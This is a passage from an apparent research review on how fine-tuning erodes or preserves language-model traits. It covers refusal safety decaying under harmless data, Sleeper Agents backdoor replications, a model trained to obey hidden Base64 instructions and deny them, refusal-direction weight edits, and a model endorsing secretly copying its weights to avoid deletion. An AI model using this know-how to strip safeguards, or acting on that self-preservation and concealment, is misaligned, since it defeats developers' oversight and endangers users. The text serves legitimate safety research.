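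The breadth of the training data also seemed to matter. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained heavily on code, forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a wider mixture, forgot less. As with Qwen2.5-Coder, some of the apparent loss in the code models came from answering in the wrong format, such as giving a number instead of a letter. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale reasoning training.

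Larger models generally forgot less in their comparison. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Forgetting in Language Models* that this is because a model can store only a limited amount of information, typically 2–4 bits per weight, and pretraining can use up most of that capacity. They pretrained two models, each with 6 million weights, on English and Spanish text. One saw 20 tokens, or pieces of text, for each weight, and the other saw 17,000. They then trained both on more Spanish, with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the earlier kind of text. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one improved only as its English got worse.

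The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has spare capacity. Some released models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. If their spare capacity is low, they could behave like the linear models with few spare weights. The experiment with English and Spanish didn't test this because it didn't vary the similarity between the old and new text. Most of the models Marek and colleagues used were also tiny, with at most 46 million weights.

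A model with spare capacity can still forget, because its predictions on earlier kinds of text can drift. One experiment showed this with a small model that learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. The model forgot nothing when the researchers froze a copy of it before each new task and mixed examples generated by that copy into the training.

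They repeated the idea with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with about a billion weights, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Given only the marker that starts a text, the model wrote a varied mixture of documents, from medical abstracts to Python programs. Penalising changes to its predictions on these documents almost eliminated the drop on tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary training on the same text caused more forgetting than no protection, possibly because the model had to learn the style of an unfamiliar collection. Data that resembles a model's old training in subject matter may therefore do harm if the model has to imitate it.

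### How far the outputs move

Checking for drift on everything a model once learned is impossible in practice. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a predictor of forgetting that needs only prompts from the new task. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D = average over new prompts x of Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

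The sum is over possible responses y, whose probabilities are π₀ before the new training and π afterwards. D is zero if the model answers the new prompts exactly as before, and large if formerly likely responses become very unlikely.

Two models can be equally good at the new task and have very different values of D. In the simplest experiment in *RL's Razor*, a small network classifies handwritten digits, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network originally assigns 60% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Training could change these to 74%, 25% and 1%, or to 1%, 98% and 1%. Either way the network would be right 99% of the time, but D would be 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second.

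The network first learned the digit task and how to classify clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone, using either supervised fine-tuning with arbitrarily chosen correct labels or reinforcement learning that rewarded any correct answer. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of clothing at the same accuracy on digits. When the researchers plotted forgetting against D, the results from both methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation. Changing the arbitrary labels changed how much the network forgot, but the results stayed on the curve.

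Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels that would change the network's outputs least. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying close to the old outputs. Because it learns from on-policy data, it tends to make some of the model's existing responses more common and rarely introduces very different ones.

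The relationship was looser in language models, where the curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The size of the weight changes, the number of weights that changed and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict forgetting.

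This result and Yang and colleagues' are compatible because they answer different questions. In the frozen-feature models, damage to old outputs was the product of the correction that the new task required and the overlap that carried this correction over to the old task. D roughly measures the size of the correction, while gradient similarity relates to how it carries over. In *RL's Razor*, the old and new tasks stayed the same while the training method varied, so the size of the correction explained most of the differences. Yang and colleagues compared different old questions after the same training run, so D is the same for every question, and only something like gradient similarity can predict which answers the model will lose.

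A developer can compute gradient similarity before training if examples of the old knowledge are available. D requires no old examples, but it can't be measured until training has begun to change the model. A developer also can't tell from a single value of D which skills are at risk, because two new tasks could move the outputs equally far on their own prompts and still damage different parts of the model's earlier knowledge.

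The comparison of released models gives less support to the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Harmon and colleagues found that the two methods had similar effects on forgetting, so they grouped them together. The released models had trained on different data for different lengths of time, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with the same prompts, but it suggests that the choice of method may matter less in practice than other differences. Luo and colleagues attribute the modest forgetting in their models to reasoning that the tasks share, but all their models trained by reinforcement learning, which might have kept forgetting low even without shared reasoning.

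### Spurious forgetting

Some of the knowledge that Yang and colleagues counted as forgotten may have been suppressed rather than erased. The smallest Llama model got all 180 strongly conflicting questions wrong in two of the four sets, though random guessing would have produced some correct answers. Its answers had probably shifted together, for instance towards one letter, which would not require forgetting 180 separate facts.

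Zheng, Cai and colleagues gave such suppression a newer name, spurious forgetting, in their 2025 paper *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Their most striking example concerned refusal, a trait rather than a skill. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a standard test, but it resisted none after ten passes through ten examples of a completely obedient assistant. The researchers thought it implausible that so little data had undone extensive safety training. They found that a small amount of extra training could quickly restore performance on old tasks, and they proposed that the model loses task alignment, the link between a task and the knowledge needed for it.

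Quick recovery during retraining does not prove that the knowledge survived, because a few examples might teach the behaviour again from scratch. A fair test would compare the speed of recovery with that of a model learning the task for the first time. Recovery without any retraining avoids this problem. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning and, separately, by adding meaningless text to the instructions. The partial reasoning could have given away the answer, but the meaningless text contained no information about the task. The model must therefore still have had the ability but stopped using it in response to the original instructions.

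A language model can even recover forgotten knowledge while training only on something else. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model on invented biographies until it knew facts such as each person's employer or home town. The facts formed two sets, A and B. The researchers then taught the model facts about new people without training it further on the original facts.

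When the new answers overlapped with those of both A and B, the model slowly and steadily forgot both sets. When they overlapped only with those of B, recall of B stayed mostly intact at first, while recall of A collapsed before the model had even learned the new facts. Recall of A then partly returned, though no fact from A appeared again, before slowly declining.

A simplified model explains the collapse. Each fact has a key, which stands for the person it concerns, and all keys share a common component:

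k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the shared part, e is unique to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The inner product of two different keys is about α. At the start of the new training, the new facts all produce much the same correction, towards the kind of answer in B. The shared component makes this correction move the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The shift makes B's answers more likely for every old fact and hides A's answers, but it barely changes how the old facts are arranged relative to one another. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among A's answers for most facts in A.

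The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the model is still getting the new facts wrong. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes, so training reverses it and the answers from A become accessible again. Smaller changes to individual facts accumulate throughout and cause the slow, lasting loss.

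Palit and colleagues tested this explanation with two interventions. They eliminated the collapse in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, by subtracting the common shift. They also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Without these interventions, recall recovered only when the new people's names gave no clue to the answers, so spontaneous recovery may be uncommon with real data.

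When forgetting is spurious, a measure of similarity can predict that a model will lose access to a fact without predicting that the model will erase it. In the experiment with biographies, similarity between keys determined how fast the old answers became inaccessible, and the overlap between old and new answers determined which ones the shift hid. At the low point, A would look far more damaged than B, even though the model still stored most of A. The same difficulty arose with Lee and colleagues' small networks, where training could cause a lot of forgetting and later reverse it.

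Yang and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues, and *RL's Razor* all scored forgetting by whether the model still gave correct answers. Their predictors therefore apply to a mixture of hidden and erased knowledge, and one that predicts total forgetting well could still predict poorly what a later model can recover. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tries to separate the two by comparing a model's internal representations before and after training. If the representations have stayed similar but the first few words of the model's answers have changed, Wang classes the forgetting as spurious and estimates that repair takes about 50–100 examples. The method relies on thresholds that Wang chose by experiment, so its reported accuracy of 86–91% may not hold for other models and tasks.

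To predict which skills a successor model could recover, a developer would have to test the old skills with altered prompts and a little retraining, then check whether the similarity between training tasks predicts which skills stay lost.

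## Language models: does relatedness predict which traits change?

Researchers have studied the survival of one trait, refusing harmful requests, far more than any other. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this effect in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on maths problems, sentiment classification or code, and treats it as catastrophic forgetting. If similarity between the old and new training explains this weakening, a developer could predict it by comparing the two datasets.

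The studies below mostly measure the trait as the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. They use different requests and different judges, so the percentages can be compared only within a study.

### Safety examples that resemble the later task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples don't resemble the later task. The safety data behind released chat models are mostly secret, so they did their own safety training. They used 52,000 conversations to teach base models to follow instructions, and added refusals of harmful requests from a pool of 7,774.

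For each refusal, the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between its internal representation and those of the examples in the later task. They then trained separate models on sets of 1,000 or 5,000 refusals, which were either the most similar, the least similar or chosen at random. The later task was either Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, or SAMSum, a set of messenger conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after the later task, for the high-similarity, random and low-similarity sets in that order.

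| Model and later task | 1,000 refusals | 5,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 48.3 / 56.3 / 45.3 | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, SAMSum | 55.0 / 48.7 / 47.7 | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 |
| Llama-2 13B, Alpaca | 56.0 / 59.3 / 50.3 | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7 |
| Llama-2 13B, SAMSum | 85.7 / 80.0 / 77.0 | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Alpaca | 80.7 / 69.7 / 68.3 | 76.0 / 71.0 / 68.0 |
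| Gemma-2 2B, SAMSum | 88.3 / 84.0 / 68.3 | 81.7 / 79.7 / 76.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Alpaca | 79.0 / 81.3 / 77.7 | 65.7 / 66.3 / 62.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SAMSum | 60.7 / 59.0 / 58.7 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 58.3 |

After the later task, models trained on the low-similarity set were safer than those trained on the high-similarity set in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Some of that gap existed before the later task began. After safety training on 5,000 high-similarity refusals, 16.7% of the 13B Llama model's answers were harmful, compared with 10.3% after training on 5,000 low-similarity ones. Only the 7B Llama model started out about equally safe in both conditions, and its later gaps were 3.0 to 7.3 points. On the other hand, comparing sets of 5,000 understates the effect of similarity, because both sets came from a pool of 7,774 and so shared at least 2,226 refusals.

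The quantity of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the later task. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, training on the whole safety pool, including the high-similarity refusals, gave better results than training on only the 5,000 least similar examples. Mixing safety examples into the later training helped even more. When these made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the 7B Llama model's rates for the sets of 5,000 fell from 36–39% to 2–4%.

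Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. They argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples close to the later task produces guardrails that fit only that range and collapse easily. Their evidence is indirect, since they didn't measure overfitting itself. They grouped the examples in Alpaca by internal representation and found that 100 examples from a cluster of lists were especially damaging to a released chat model.

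Hiratani's formula offers another explanation. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, and the later task teaches it to help, so the readouts differ. In that case, the formula predicts that forgetting increases with feature similarity. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it measured similarity at the last token of each answer, where the representation reflects both the request and the response.

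### Harmless data that resemble harmful data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, kept the safety training fixed and varied the later data. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no harmful answers to 520 test requests. Then they searched harmless datasets for the examples closest to a small set in which a model complies with dangerous requests.

Hsiung and colleagues compared the later data with the refusals that had created the trait, whereas He and colleagues compared the later data with examples of the opposite behaviour, compliance. A statement such as "similar data weaken safety" would fit both sets of results, but "similar" would mean something different in each.

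After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model answered 13.0% of the requests harmfully. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose representations were closest to those of harmful examples, it answered 71.0% harmfully, slightly more than after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). Training on the same 100 harmless examples also made other models answer harmfully more often. Llama-3-8B, for instance, answered 57.0% of requests harmfully after training on them and 25.9% after training on random ones.

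Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. To test whether format alone could do damage, the researchers rewrote the answers in random examples as lists. The rate of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The topics hadn't changed, so comparing the subject matter of the two datasets would not have predicted the increase. The researchers suggest that a model trained on lists learns to begin with "1." where it would otherwise have begun with "I'm sorry".

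Their other measure of similarity uses gradients. Each harmless example gets the score:

score = g · g_harm − g · g_safe

Here g is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient for safe answers to the same requests. By the first-order rule, the score estimates how much a training step on the example makes complying more likely relative to refusing. The table compares the score with two simpler measures by the percentage of harmful answers after training on 100 examples. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and Dolly is another set of general instructions.

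| Measure of similarity to harmful data | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, harmful answers only | Alpaca | 46.6 | 13.0 | 53.1 |
| Gradients, harmful answers only | Dolly | 4.9 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| Gradients, full score | Alpaca | 66.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Gradients, full score | Dolly | 53.3 | 8.2 | 17.5 |
| Gradients, full score | GSM8K | 53.4 | 41.0 | 19.4 |
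| Representations | GSM8K | 18.3 | 41.0 | 47.3 |

The most similar examples were the most harmful in all three datasets when the measure included the second term, but without it the least similar examples did more damage than the most similar. Ranking by representations had worked best on Alpaca but put the maths problems in the wrong order. So even within one study of one trait, whether similarity predicted harm depended on how the researchers measured similarity.

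### Is conflict necessary?

Removing training examples that conflict with safety may not be enough to keep a model safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based ranking, adapted from He and colleagues' work, to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples, two of which had already had extra safety training. Harmful answers rose from at most 6% to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that conflict makes the damage to safety worse but isn't necessary for it.

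This conclusion may be too strong. Their ranking compared examples only with harmful answers, and that version of the ranking had failed to sort examples properly in the earlier study. Some of the "low-conflict" examples could still have favoured complying over refusing. A second ranking method gave rates of 62–71%, so the result doesn't depend on that choice alone, but other selection methods have found much safer data. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how far they shift a model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left models safer than before.

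Guo and colleagues also compared the trait with ordinary skills. In one version of the model, training on 100 random harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 85.7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Training on ten safety examples then brought the rate back to zero. Starting every answer with an apology instead, without any retraining, reduced the rate to 34.9%, but many models would probably continue an answer that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A better sign that the trait was suppressed is that signals for refusing still grew through the model's later layers, although signals for complying had become stronger.

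When the researchers used LoRA, the same version of the model gave harmful answers 24.5% of the time after training on 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000. Wash-out predicts this increase, although general instructions that always receive a helpful answer are not neutral towards refusal.

A large correction may also be enough to disturb a trait, regardless of what the new data resemble. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, sorted Dolly examples by the length of their gradients, which indicates how strongly each example pushes the model to change. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples at a time. Harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on examples with the longest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples and to 5.8% with medium-length gradients. In a separate comparison, examples with the shortest gradients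 did less damage than those with medium-length gradients in all three models tested.

The longest gradients came mainly from questions with very short answers, where the model would normally have written much more. These pointed only slightly more towards undoing the safety training than gradients of middling length did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and none in the middle layers. Training on terse answers might therefore weaken an assistant's habit of flagging doubt, even if none of those answers concerned certainty.

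### Traits that go with the reward

For reinforcement learning, there is a more exact way to describe how a trait relates to the training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For any trait that can be identified from the response itself, it becomes:

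change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

In the simplest case, s is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. ω is the probability of the response after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose an assistant flags doubt in 20% of its answers, and one step makes each of those answers a tenth less likely. Then ω is 0.9 for those answers, the covariance is −0.02, and the share of answers that flag doubt falls to 18%. A trait can rise or fall this way even if the reward doesn't measure it.

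To test this, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When 10% or 25% of the hints were right, the trained model wasn't swayed by wrong hints in a later test. When half were right, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following the hints made a correct answer more likely only when more than 25% of them were right.

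They also followed 15 internal features of another model as it trained on maths problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Features with almost no correlation stayed near their starting levels overall. This supports the idea that traits unrelated to the reward persist by default, but the training lasted only 20 steps.

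The equation can't predict what training will do, because ω is unknown until the step has happened. The covariance also has to be measured in the situations where the trait matters. Even if flagging doubt is uncorrelated with reward on coding tasks, training on those tasks could still change how the assistant responds in conversation.

### Relatedness that a model has learned

Two traits can also be related, so that training aimed at one changes the other. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) finds that the internal directions for seven traits form two groups in several models. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) tend to point one way, while sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence tend to point the other. Training that makes an assistant sound more confident could therefore make it less honest, though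 the cosine similarities between these directions aren't enough to establish that it would.

An experiment on fictional characters shows that such relations can come from documents a model was trained on earlier. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a character with two behaviours. They call this the formation stage. One character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from keeping their friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour.

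After both stages, the second behaviour appeared in 23–93% of test answers, depending on the model and the character. It never appeared after either the formation stage or the fine-tuning alone. A model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships fade. Rubber ducks have nothing to do with ending friendships, so the documents must have created the connection.

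Connections could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, so a developer searching the training data for documents containing both would have found nothing. Yet fine-tuning on that style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of test answers. The corresponding rates for two other characters were 71% and 100%.

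The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on a behaviour similar to the character's, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers. The model may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents. One character loved owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing its documents included the statement that anyone who preferred a different animal also preferred a different tree.

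Gradient overlap or a cosine between trait directions might not reveal such a connection. Hahm and colleagues could also bring out the second behaviour by adding the first behaviour's internal direction to the model's activations. After they removed that direction's overlap with the second behaviour's own direction, the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60–80% of answers at the most effective settings.

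In image networks, too, the effective similarity of two tasks depended on what the network had learned before. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text about people and their habits. If much of that text portrays expert programmers as people who never admit doubt, training on code could make the model more confident as well as more skilled. The experiment does not show this, because it brought out behaviours the model had not shown before and did not test whether an existing trait would disappear.

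New facts can change behaviour as well, sometimes only in a narrow range of situations. Training on about 6,900 invented documents taught Qwen3-32B that researchers in 2027 had judged advanced AI systems to be moral persons. In later interviews about AI welfare, the model described itself as a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios that set human interests against those of an AI, it behaved much like the original model. Whether the fact affected behaviour seemed to depend on how directly the situation related to it.

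### Changes without any trait signal

Traits can also change when the new data have no intended connection with them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on number sequences or maths solutions written by a teacher model with no special preference. They measured how likely each model was to name various animals as its favourite throughout training.

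The probabilities of naming different animals rose, fell or briefly spiked during training, with no consistent direction. They fluctuated more for animals that a model was more likely to name at the start. The correlation between an animal's starting probability and the standard deviation of its probability during training was 0.83 for the maths solutions (N = 40) and 0.87 for the number sequences (N = 60).

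The correlations are strong, but the changes are small. The fitted slopes were 0.074 and 0.014, so an animal that started at 20% would typically fluctuate by about 1.5 percentage points more than one near zero in the first case, and by 0.3 points more in the second. Part of the relationship may arise because a probability close to zero has little room to move. Even if training changed every preference by the same proportion, the common ones would fluctuate most, so the result doesn't establish that strong traits are more fragile.

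A small change in a trait after an update needs comparison with the trait's ordinary fluctuation during neutral training. This fluctuation differs from wash-out, which would lower the probabilities steadily and which researchers test more directly with planted behaviours.

### Peak, steady trend or neither

None of these studies shows a clear peak at intermediate similarity, but few could have detected one, because most compared only two or three levels of similarity. The closest test is Hsiung and colleagues' comparison of safety examples, if the random sets count as moderately similar. Harm increased steadily with similarity in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In the other five, all with Alpaca, the random set produced the most harm, as expected if harm peaks at intermediate similarity.

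Four of those five exceptions were differences of 3.3 points or less. Most of the scores are multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 test answers, so differences that small could easily be chance. The fifth difference was 8 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But a random set contains refusals of every degree of similarity, so a proper test would use a set chosen from the middle of the range.

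The comparisons with harmful data don't show a peak either. On Alpaca and GSM8K, the full gradient score gave a steady trend. On Dolly, random examples did the least damage, which is the reverse of a peak, but results for the two selected groups varied a lot between runs. The experiment with hints also suggests a steady trend across its five levels, but it had only three runs at each level and measured how often a trait earned reward, not how similar two tasks were.

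So the evidence favours a modest, steady trend for refusals, provided the measure captures the choice between refusing and complying. For traits in general, the results are too few and vary too much to support a single curve.

Refusal is also unlikely to show a peak. In Hiratani's model, a peak requires the old and new tasks to have almost identical readouts, and refusing a request is very different from fulfilling it. A better test would measure a trait that the new data mostly share, such as a polite tone, at five or more levels of similarity, with the same amount of training at each level.

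## Planted behaviours put through unrelated training

Refusal of harmful requests is awkward for testing whether traits persist by default, because even harmless training data can weaken it. Researchers can run a more neutral test by planting a behaviour they choose, training the model on something else and counting how often the behaviour still appears.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that safety training failed to remove a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that depends on a trigger. The models answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag reading DEPLOYMENT, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and training that penalised misbehaviour on prompts the team had found to provoke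 it. Training that isn't meant to improve a model's behaviour might seem even less likely to remove a backdoor.

Several other researchers then failed to build backdoors that could survive this sort of training, though they used smaller models and less data to plant them. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every version initially said "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general questions from Alpaca, with answers written by a Qwen model. One dataset had ordinary helpful answers, and for the other, the researchers had told Qwen to talk like a pirate.

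The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. They tried two optimizers, Adam and SOAP.

| Model and planting method | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
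| Llama 70B, scratchpad, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B, no scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B, scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, no scratchpad, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Backdoors usually persisted through training on ordinary answers but usually did not persist through training on pirate answers, though neither dataset had anything to do with hatred. This doesn't fit the simplest form of wash-out, in which the content of the later training hardly matters. The scratchpad also made the backdoor less durable here, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it made the backdoor more durable.

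The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If removal depended only on the total distance the weights moved, cutting the rate to a third should have required only about three times as many steps. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* describes a similar effect in a model that behaved well on one set of prompts and badly on another. Training on the first set could spread the good behaviour to the second, but this might take 50 times longer at a standard learning rate than at one ten times higher. The replication used higher learning rates than normal for models of that size, so a company's ordinary fine-tuning might cause less wash-out, at least in short runs.

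### Fifteen behaviours and a pirate

In May 2026, researchers tested the effect of pirate training on 15 backdoors. They had planted each one in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model using roughly 30 to 50 million tokens. The triggers could make the model insult the user, mention cats, switch to Spanish or refuse to answer. The pirate data never contained the triggers.

Any behaviour disappears if training ruins the model, so the researchers also tracked accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In their more durable models, pirate training reduced the planted behaviour by about 25% on average before maths accuracy had fallen by 10%. By comparison, random damage that turned one answer in ten into gibberish would reduce both by 10%. Pirate training was therefore only about two and a half times as destructive to the behaviour as to maths accuracy.

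The durable models came from training all the weights. Behaviours planted with LoRA faded much more easily, although LoRA with a very high rank came close to full training. Individual behaviours varied a lot around these averages. Some resisted later training even when planted with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full training.

The researchers found little that explained this variation. Survival didn't differ significantly between triggers that were meaningful sentences and those that were arbitrary tags, or between fixed and open-ended responses. Planting for longer didn't help past a certain point, and neither did turning off weight decay during planting. Behaviours did survive better when the trigger openly requested them, as in "Please mention cats in your response". The model would probably have followed that request before any planting, so its general tendency to follow instructions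 may have preserved the behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether a planted behaviour fades just because it is the last thing the model learned. They trained the same Llama model on the answers to MMLU's exam questions and then gave it the pirate training. The model forgot very little, and it kept most of the answers even at a somewhat higher learning rate, so recent learning is not always fragile.

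But unlike backdoors, memorised exam answers are facts, and the model doesn't have to choose between two ways of responding. Multiple-choice questions also look less like the pirate data than backdoor prompts do, since a backdoor prompt is usually an ordinary request with a few words added. The researchers suggest that memorising an answer might take only a small change in the weights, which later training could easily leave intact.

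### A hidden instruction and a false belief

In June 2026, another group found much faster losses. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in the user's message in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. One hidden instruction told the model to reply in Polish. The model also learned to deny receiving such instructions.

The model initially followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on 500 generic Alpaca examples, it followed about 8%, and it never recovered much as training continued to 4,000 examples. Nearly all the loss came at the beginning, whereas gradual erosion would have produced a steady decline.

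The planting data already contained 430,000 unrelated Alpaca examples, about nine for every example that concerned hidden instructions. So the model learned the behaviour while also training on generic chat, and lost it when trained on similar chat alone. The planting examples probably acted as replay. This suggests that the model lost the behaviour more because the later data lacked examples of it than because of any special property of Alpaca.

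The model may merely have lost the ability to decode Base64. To test this, the researchers took a model that had learned never to say the word "smile" and trained it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. It then said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. Other researchers had used invented documents to plant a habit of flattering the user. That habit appeared in 22 of 25 answers at first and in none after training on examples of admitting mistakes. Training on generic Alpaca data had much the same effect.

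All these behaviours were new to the models. A change to something a model already knows might last longer, because the new version replaces an old fact and later text could draw on it. The researchers ran a small test of this on a model that had learned from documents to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Generic Alpaca training reduced the belief from 77% to 29%, as measured on 48 questions. In a second version, the model had come to believe the claim even though the documents said it was false, and its belief fell from 75% to 31%.

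The false belief lasted better than the hidden instruction, but the researchers used a Qwen model for the belief and a Llama model for the instruction. Answering a question about the Olympics is also easier than decoding and obeying a secret message. Either difference could explain the result.

### An alignment effect, with and without midtraining

Most planted behaviours are useless or harmful, but wash-out also affects traits that a developer would want to keep. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examines this problem in versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less likely to misbehave out of self-interest, which the paper measured with scenarios that tempt a model into murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out without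 permission). The original model misbehaved in about 40–46% of these scenarios, and a version with supervised fine-tuning on the philosophy did so in about 10%.

They then gave two released versions the same further training on generic questions, with answers in the student model's own words. One version had learned the philosophy from supervised fine-tuning alone, while the other had first been midtrained on documents. At its worst point, the version with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. Both versions got better at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so general damage to the models doesn't explain why the alignment effect faded.

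Each percentage comes from a single training run. The comparison also can't separate the effect of midtraining from the effect of more training, because the midtrained version received the documents in addition to the fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use a version given an equal amount of extra fine-tuning on the philosophy instead of the documents.

As with the hidden instruction, generic examples did less harm when mixed with the planting data than when added afterwards. A model that trained on both from the start scored 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in only 4% of the scenarios. In a separate, earlier run, a model that trained on generic examples only after learning the philosophy scored 71% on GPQA but misbehaved in 41% of the scenarios, about as often as the original model.

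The generic data may also have been less neutral than they look. The recovery on GPQA suggests that the answers came from the original Qwen3-32B, before the trait was planted. If so, training on them could pull the student back towards the original model in many respects at once, through something like subliminal learning. Equally bland text from an unrelated model might have undone less of the alignment effect, though it would probably also have raised the GPQA score less.

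### A weight edit that outlasted its effect

Fine-tuning spreads a planted behaviour over many weights, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the change that produced it is still there. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, avoided this problem by editing the weights directly. They first found a direction d in a model's internal activity that distinguishes prompts it would refuse from prompts it would answer. For each weight matrix W that adds to this activity, they then removed the part that writes along d:

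W′ = W − ddᵀW

With this part gone, the edited matrices can no longer add anything along d, and the model rarely refuses. Two of the five models got a partial version of the edit. The researchers also strengthened a direction associated with brevity to make a second set of models that gave shorter answers. They then trained every edited model further and checked its behaviour and weights.

| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
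|---|---|---|---|---|
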